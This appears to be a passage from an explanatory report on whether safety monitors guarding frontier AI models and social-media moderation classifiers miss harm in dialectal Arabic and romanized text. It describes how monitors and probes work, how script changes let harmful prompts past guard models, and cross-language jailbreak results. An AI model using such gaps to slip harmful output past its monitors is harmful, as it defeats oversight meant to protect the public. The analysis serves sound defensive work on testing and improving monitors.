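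If most of the new training examples come from posts that moderators removed, the retrained classifier may learn to treat digits inside words or missing dots as signs of harm in themselves. It would then flag the Friday greeting and posts by people who have always written in Arabizi, giving the writers another reason to change their spelling. To avoid this, developers need harmless examples with the same spellings.

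They could also remove the dots from all text, in training and in live use, so that dotted and dotless spellings match. This would defeat one trick, but the classifier would have to tell "girl" from "house" by context, and it would still miss coded emojis. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that users have to keep inventing new disguises because models learn the old ones.

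### Language models and the missing error rates

Meta is now replacing much of its human review with language models. Meta (2026) announced systems that cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and said it would rely less on outside moderators. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have already taken over half of all requests for human review.

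Using language models for moderation could help with dialects, since a model may have learned Moroccan Arabic from general text even if few moderators know it. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, see possible gains in low-resource languages but urge Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The Board also has reason to watch how the models treat politics, since in its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), ten commercial models refused 34 percent of requests to write criticism of governments and leaders in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. That test covered writing, so it doesn't show how the models would moderate such criticism.

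According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods. The early results in the document cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, and are not broken down by language. If the reviewers who supply the reference labels don't know a dialect, the test will penalize a model for reading it correctly.

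The closest thing to a public error rate is a global figure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. With hundreds of billions of posts and comments each quarter, that could still mean more than 100 million mistakes. The percentage is also calculated over all content, the vast majority of which Meta never acted on, rather than over removals. If Meta removed 0.2 percent of all content and a quarter of those removals were wrong, the published figure would be 0.05 percent.

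The global rate is an average, so it can also hide a problem with one dialect. If 0.05 percent of all content were in Palestinian Arabic, wrongly removing all of it would raise the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Missed harm is even harder to measure from outside. BSR found that Meta had no specific metric for it in 2021. Meta estimates how common some violations are by having reviewers label samples, but the estimates depend on the reviewers. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent after Meta changed its reviewers' training and procedures. Reviewers who can't follow a dialect may label abuse as harmless, which would make the estimates too low. Meta also plans to use AI for these estimates, but this won't help if that AI misreads the same Moroccan insults that its moderation AI does.

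## Does the evidence carry over to monitors guarding frontier models?

Most research on dialectal and romanized text tests small encoders or open guard models. The companies behind frontier models, the most capable chatbots, run their own monitors, which outsiders can't inspect. The case that these monitors are also weak on such text rests on four premises:

1. Frontier models write competently in dialects and in Latin letters.
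2. Their monitors learned from little text of this kind.
3. Classifiers miss more harm in forms of writing that their training data lacked.
4. This is true of models' responses as well as of social media posts and prompts.

If all four hold, a monitor catches less harm in dialectal and romanized text than you would expect from its headline figures. The evidence is strongest for missed harm in an unfamiliar script and weakest for model responses.

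### Frontier models can write in dialect, but may seldom do so

A monitor that fails in Moroccan Arabic lets little harm through unless the model it guards can write usable instructions in that dialect. Frontier models now know many smaller languages well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0 percent on an exam-style test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0 percent on a test of cultural knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general release, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organizations.) These tests measure understanding more than writing, and the averages don't show how the model handles dialects or romanized text.

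Some evidence on how well frontier models write dialectal and romanized text comes from translation. GPT-5.5 almost always used only Latin letters when asked for romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, and native speakers found Gemini's Egyptian Arabic largely authentic. A model that can translate a text into Egyptian Arabic can probably also write a new one in it.

But the chatbots in SalamahBench nearly always answered in MSA. If frontier models do the same, their monitors rarely receive dialect unless a user asks for it. Anthropic states that Claude typically replies in the language of the user's message, which leaves open whether it also follows the user's dialect or script. The first premise therefore holds for what models can do, but each company would have to count the dialectal and romanized responses in its own logs to learn how often its monitor receives them.

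### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about their monitors

Anthropic's card has several figures on safety, but none gives a monitor's miss rate in a particular language, dialect or script.

| Figure for Fable 5.1 | Production monitors running? | Languages | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled harmlessly: 94.67% through the developer interface, 99.53% on Claude.ai | No | Seven, including Arabic and Hindi | One total for all languages |
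| Harmless requests refused: 0% and 0.34% | No | The same seven | One total for all languages |
| Share of harmful cyber examples that the classifiers flagged | Yes | Not stated | By kind of cyber harm |
| Attacks by two outside testing firms, more than 13,200 requests in all | Yes | Not stated | By firm |

The first two rows describe the model's own behaviour. The higher figure on Claude.ai reflects the instructions that Anthropic gives the model there. The totals also limit how high the failure rate in any one language can be. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts and every failure on Claude.ai were in Arabic, the model would have failed on 3.3 percent of the Arabic prompts (7 × 0.47). The same calculation for the developer interface gives a maximum of 37 percent. Of the two totals, therefore, only the one for Claude.ai rules out a very bad result in standard Arabic or Hindi.

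The card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test of harmful cyber examples, meaning that the test has become too easy to reveal further improvement. The card doesn't give the languages of the examples. If they were all in English, the result wouldn't show how often the classifiers miss harmful examples in Arabizi.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Like Meta's global error rate, this average over all users could hide constant false alarms in one form of writing.

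Anthropic also sampled real traffic to measure how often its classifiers block legitimate security work, and used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive. If one session in 1,000 were in Arabizi, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five.

Anthropic has since upgraded the model these figures describe, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a related gap, because its jailbreak results leave out the production classifiers. Neither card is evidence about Google's monitors.

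The second premise, that monitors guarding frontier models were trained on little dialectal and romanized text, is likely but unconfirmed. To check it, an outsider would need to know how much of this text each monitor was trained on. The best available guide is the open guard models, whose developers report little training on such text. But a large company may have used advantages that these developers lacked, including millions of real conversations and models that can generate dialectal text cheaply.

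### From posts and prompts to responses

The third premise has good support for changes of script, mainly from the BanglaShield tests. The evidence for dialects is more mixed. In ArabicDialectSafety, the classifier did worst on Moroccan, despite having trained on it. But the CREST classifier lost little performance on related languages outside its training data, though the tests were mostly machine-translated.

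Far fewer tests concern responses. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports one. It used GPT-5.2 to label 1.9 million responses in ten languages and compared the model's labels with those of two people on 300 responses. The table lists this check with the others.

| Test | Text classified | Form of writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaShield | Prompts | Bangla script and Latin letters | Two guard models missed about twice as many romanized prompts |
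| ArabicDialectSafety, classifier | Prompts | MSA and five dialects | Weakest in Moroccan |
| SalamahBench, guard models | Responses | Almost all MSA | Guards caught between 6.7% and 89.0% of unsafe responses |
| ArabicDialectSafety, judge | Responses | Arabic, variety not reported | GPT-5.2 agreed with a person at a kappa of 0.44 |
| Zhang and colleagues, judge | Responses | Ten languages in their standard forms | GPT-5.2 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 |

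None of these tests measures how often a monitor misses harmful responses in dialect or romanized text, which the argument requires. The fourth premise therefore depends on how similar responses are to prompts.

Chatbot responses could well be easier to classify than user prompts. Chatbots spell more consistently than people, and a full answer contains more evidence than a one-line question. Suppose a classifier has a 30 percent chance of recognizing the harm in each sentence of a ten-sentence answer. If the chances are independent, it recognizes the harm at least once in 97 percent of such answers (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a classifier that can't read romanized Bangla will probably fail on all ten sentences for the same reason, so the extra length helps very little.

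Responses are in some ways harder to classify than prompts, since a harmful answer often contains no insults and may make sense only alongside the prompt. A monitor that misses romanized prompts will probably miss romanized responses more often than responses in the standard script. The size of that difference is unknown and can't be estimated from results on prompts.

### Monitors that share the model's knowledge of a language

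A frontier company can use something other than a small, separate guard model. Anthropic lists real-time probes among its production safeguards and describes sampling traffic with linear probes. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each of the chatbot's activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

Like the OMNIGUARD classifier, a probe might recognize harm in Moroccan Arabic without training on Moroccan examples, because the chatbot's internal representations already encode the meaning. This is the best reason to doubt that results from MARBERT or PolyGuard apply to frontier monitors.

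A probe is limited by the labelled examples that set its weights. Suppose harmful content shifts the activations equally far in English and Moroccan Arabic, but in directions 60 degrees apart. A probe aligned with the English direction would register only half of the Moroccan Arabic shift, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Harmful answers in Moroccan Arabic could then stay below a threshold that developers chose for English. Experiments would have to establish whether the actual angle is closer to 10 degrees or 60.

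A model can also understand a request in two scripts but respond differently to each. GPT-4.1 mini refused to answer the question about poisoning a fox when it was written in Bangla script, but answered it when it was written in Latin letters. This example involves the model's own refusal, but a probe could fail in a similar way.

A company can instead use a large language model as the monitor. GPT-5.2's agreement with the human labels suggests that this works well in standard languages, though less well than in English, where Zhang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.96. Two of the researchers provided the human labels for the comparison with GPT-5.2. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but for other languages they relied on Google Translate, which could hide errors a native speaker would notice.

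GPT-5.2's kappa was much lower in the ArabicDialectSafety test. The two checks differ too much to compare directly, but good agreement across ten languages doesn't guarantee good agreement in every Arabic test.

Running a large model on every response takes a lot of compute, so it often judges only what a lighter classifier has flagged. Probes take little enough compute to run on every response. The evidence from open guard models is more relevant if a company's first layer is a small separate classifier than if it is a probe, because a probe's gap in dialect may be much smaller than theirs.

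### Code, formulas and technical terms

Some dangerous content looks much the same in every language. Ransomware is code whether the explanation around it is in English or Egyptian Arabic. Chemical formulas, quantities and the names of software flaws tend to stay in Latin letters and digits. A monitor could catch such content without understanding the surrounding sentences.

This objection is convincing for much of cybersecurity. Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5.1, for example, aim at results such as encrypting a victim's files or copying stolen data to another server. The harmful part of a successful answer would be mostly code, so a language gap is likely to be small, at least for responses that contain the finished program.

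But the same terms appear in harmless answers. A nurse and a poisoner may both receive an answer that names a drug and a dose, and the surrounding words show which answer is dangerous. A monitor that relies on the terms alone either flags both answers or passes both. Flagging both can make a service much less useful to people with harmless questions. For example, when a question triggers Fable 5's biology safeguards, the service switches to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic expects far fewer of them when people ask about lab results or symptoms. A monitor has to understand Moroccan to distinguish such questions from dangerous ones in that language.

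Other harms involve few technical terms. Fraud, stalking and threats use ordinary vocabulary, which is also where dialects differ most from the standard language.

Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts that became unusually hard to handle safely in a particular language, and found them concentrated in theft, property crime and weapons. More abstract subjects, such as discrimination, had smaller gaps. The researchers point to earlier work in which language models represented physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. These results count against assuming that weapons are exempt from language gaps, but Zhang and colleagues' prompts are short everyday requests, so they don't show that monitors miss technical weapons instructions.

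### If the model refuses anyway

A monitor matters less if the model refuses harmful requests in every language. Refusals seem to carry over fairly well to Arabic dialects. Some models show a small Dialect Shift in SalamahBench, and unsafe rates are low in ArabicDialectSafety, although its judge probably missed many unsafe responses.

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest recent test of this question. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations, each combining a model with a setting for how random its word choices are. Every configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language.

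| Model family | Responses judged unsafe | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones. GPT models followed the expected pattern more closely and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

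Grok probably didn't seem safer in Bengali just because it failed to understand the questions. The researchers classed only 2.2 percent of its answers as failures to understand, and correcting for them changed its unsafe rates by less than one point.

Counting 22 configurations overstates how widespread the reversal is, because different settings of one model aren't independent. The 16 Grok configurations are apparently four models at four settings each, and the DeepSeek ones are a single model that was rarely unsafe in any language. The reversal also depends on the prompts. On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but they included eight GPT configurations in place of eight of the Grok ones. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern yet.

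To separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer, they fitted a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to compare students who take different tests:

probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's ability to stay safe, where θ is its general ability and δ is an adjustment for the language. The second bracket is the prompt's difficulty, which combines its difficulty in English (β), the general difficulty of the language (γ) and the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language (τ). The factor α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

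For a model with θ = 1, a prompt with β = −1, and α = 1, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88 percent, because the other terms are zero. If the prompt has a τ of 1.5 in Javanese and nothing else changes, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62 percent. The average for Javanese could hide this drop if other prompts became easier.

Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, and for most prompts a poor translation wasn't the reason for a high value. A few extreme cases came from bad translations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

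Other evidence on refusals is divided. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that vulnerabilities increase significantly in low-resource languages. It cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 complied with up to 79 percent of harmful requests in such languages, compared with under 15 percent in high-resource ones. GPT-4 is now very old. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested newer models as agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, and found no consistent increase outside English. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu. French has abundant training data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain these differences.

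We therefore can't assume that every frontier model is less safe in a smaller language. But these studies measure the model's refusals, and none tests a deployed monitor. They also use standard languages. MultiJail, for example, includes only one variety of Arabic and no romanized Bengali.

A higher refusal rate also doesn't necessarily make up for a worse monitor. The share of harmful requests that succeed is the share that the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that the monitor misses. Grok answers 22.0 percent of harmful requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. If a monitor missed 10 percent of the harmful answers in English and 40 percent in Bengali, 2.2 percent of the English requests would succeed, compared with 4.9 percent of the Bengali ones. Bengali would be safer overall only if the monitor missed less than 18 percent of the harmful answers in that language.

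The two layers may also fail on the same requests. Zhang and colleagues found that three judges disagreed on 17.7 percent of responses to the 100 prompts whose difficulty changed most between languages, and on 9.8 percent of responses to the other prompts. The overall relationship was weak, but it suggests that requests a model handles inconsistently across languages are also somewhat harder to judge.

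### Changes to the monitor and their costs

The argument makes it likely that monitors are weaker on romanized text and plausible that they are weaker on dialects, but it doesn't show by how much. That is enough reason for a company to test its monitor, and some remedies are useful even before the test results arrive.

| Change | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for each variety | Reveals weaknesses that a total hides | Hundreds of labels per variety |
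| Separate thresholds | Corrects scores that are too low throughout a variety | Many harmless conversations, and errors in identifying the variety |
| Paired tests | Isolates the effect of dialect or script | Native speakers to rewrite responses |
| Escalation of unfamiliar text | Adds a second check where the monitor is weakest | Computation, delay and reviewers' time |
| Native-speaker review | Finds errors that several models share | Few qualified people, who have to read harmful material |

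A useful report would give the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each variety, along with the number of responses and who labelled them. It should report results for Arabizi and Arabic script separately. A good result in MSA can't substitute for testing the dialects, since Abdelnasser and colleagues found that MSA results predicted neither the direction nor the size of a model's change in safety.

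Publishing the figures also carries a risk, because people seeking harmful help could use them to find the forms of writing that a monitor handles worst. A company could give the full figures to outside auditors and publish only the list of varieties, the sample sizes and the worst error rate, without naming the variety it belongs to.

Suppose developers want a separate threshold for Moroccan that interrupts 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. They would need about 43,000 harmless Moroccan conversations to establish that the rate is between 0.07 and 0.13 percent. Estimating a rate of 1 percent with the same relative precision would take about 4,200. Developers may therefore have to give a small variety the same threshold as related ones, or accept a rougher estimate.

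SalamahBench and BanglaShield pair prompts, but a company testing an output monitor needs paired responses. Native speakers could rewrite the same harmful and harmless answers in MSA, in a dialect and in Arabizi, so that only the form of writing changes. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model might help to choose which subjects to cover. It predicted unsafe answers fairly well even in a language excluded from the data used to fit it (AUC 0.875), although it predicts failures by the chatbot, not by the monitor.

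Monitors for chemical weapons are hard to test in dialect because few people know both the dialect and the chemistry, and a developer wouldn't want to circulate the most dangerous answers among translators. As a harmless substitute, the developer could train a probe on only English examples to recognize instructions for making soap, then measure how many it finds in Moroccan Arabic and Arabizi. A large drop from the English detection rate would suggest that probes for dangerous chemistry lose accuracy too.

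A monitoring system could send unfamiliar responses to a stronger classifier, or convert them to the usual script and check them again. It can estimate how unfamiliar a response is by comparing the response's vector with those of the monitor's training examples. Standard language identification tools are a poor substitute for this comparison, since they tend to fail on Arabizi.

Suppose the ordinary monitor catches 40 percent of harmful romanized responses and the stronger classifier catches 85 percent. If the program recognizes 90 percent of romanized responses as unfamiliar and sends them to the stronger classifier, the system catches 80.5 percent of the harmful ones (0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40). This would close most of the gap between the monitor and the classifier without new safety labels.

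People can't do the whole second check. If a service produces a million responses a day and 1 percent are unfamiliar, reading all 10,000 at a minute each would take 167 hours. If the stronger classifier sends them only the most suspicious 3 percent, reading those 300 would take five hours. The reviewers need to know the variety, or the service will repeat the problems that moderators described in the Maghreb. They should also read a small random sample of the responses that the stronger classifier cleared, to learn what it misses.

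### Why not block unfamiliar text?

A cautious company might prefer to block every response that its monitor can't classify reliably. This would take very little computation and catch nearly all the harm in unfamiliar text, but it would also block a great deal of harmless text. If 5 of the 10,000 unfamiliar responses in the example were harmful, the rule would block those 5 along with 9,995 harmless ones.

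The people affected would mostly be writing the way they normally do. Most of the Hindi messages in the Indian health data, for example, were in Latin letters. If a chatbot replied the same way, a monitor that blocked romanized Hindi would withhold most of the chatbot's answers to those users, and people writing in English wouldn't notice.

Blocking would also affect the next version of the classifier if developers train it on blocked responses as examples of harm. It could learn that Latin letters in a Hindi conversation are themselves a sign of harm, the kind of false association that *HaloGuard 1.0* warns against.

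A fallback to a weaker model is milder than a block, but it would be unfair for the same reason. A biology safeguard affects people only when they ask about certain subjects. If unfamiliar writing triggered the fallback, a Moroccan who writes in Arabizi would get the weaker model for every question, from lab results to homework. Some users would switch to French or Modern Standard Arabic to avoid it, as some Arabic speakers changed their spelling to keep their social media posts from being removed, but people who write neither comfortably would not have that option.

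With escalation, most of these users still get their answers, because the service withholds a response only if the second check finds harm. But if that check takes two seconds, Arabizi users wait two seconds longer than everyone else for each reply until the company trains its ordinary monitor on their writing.
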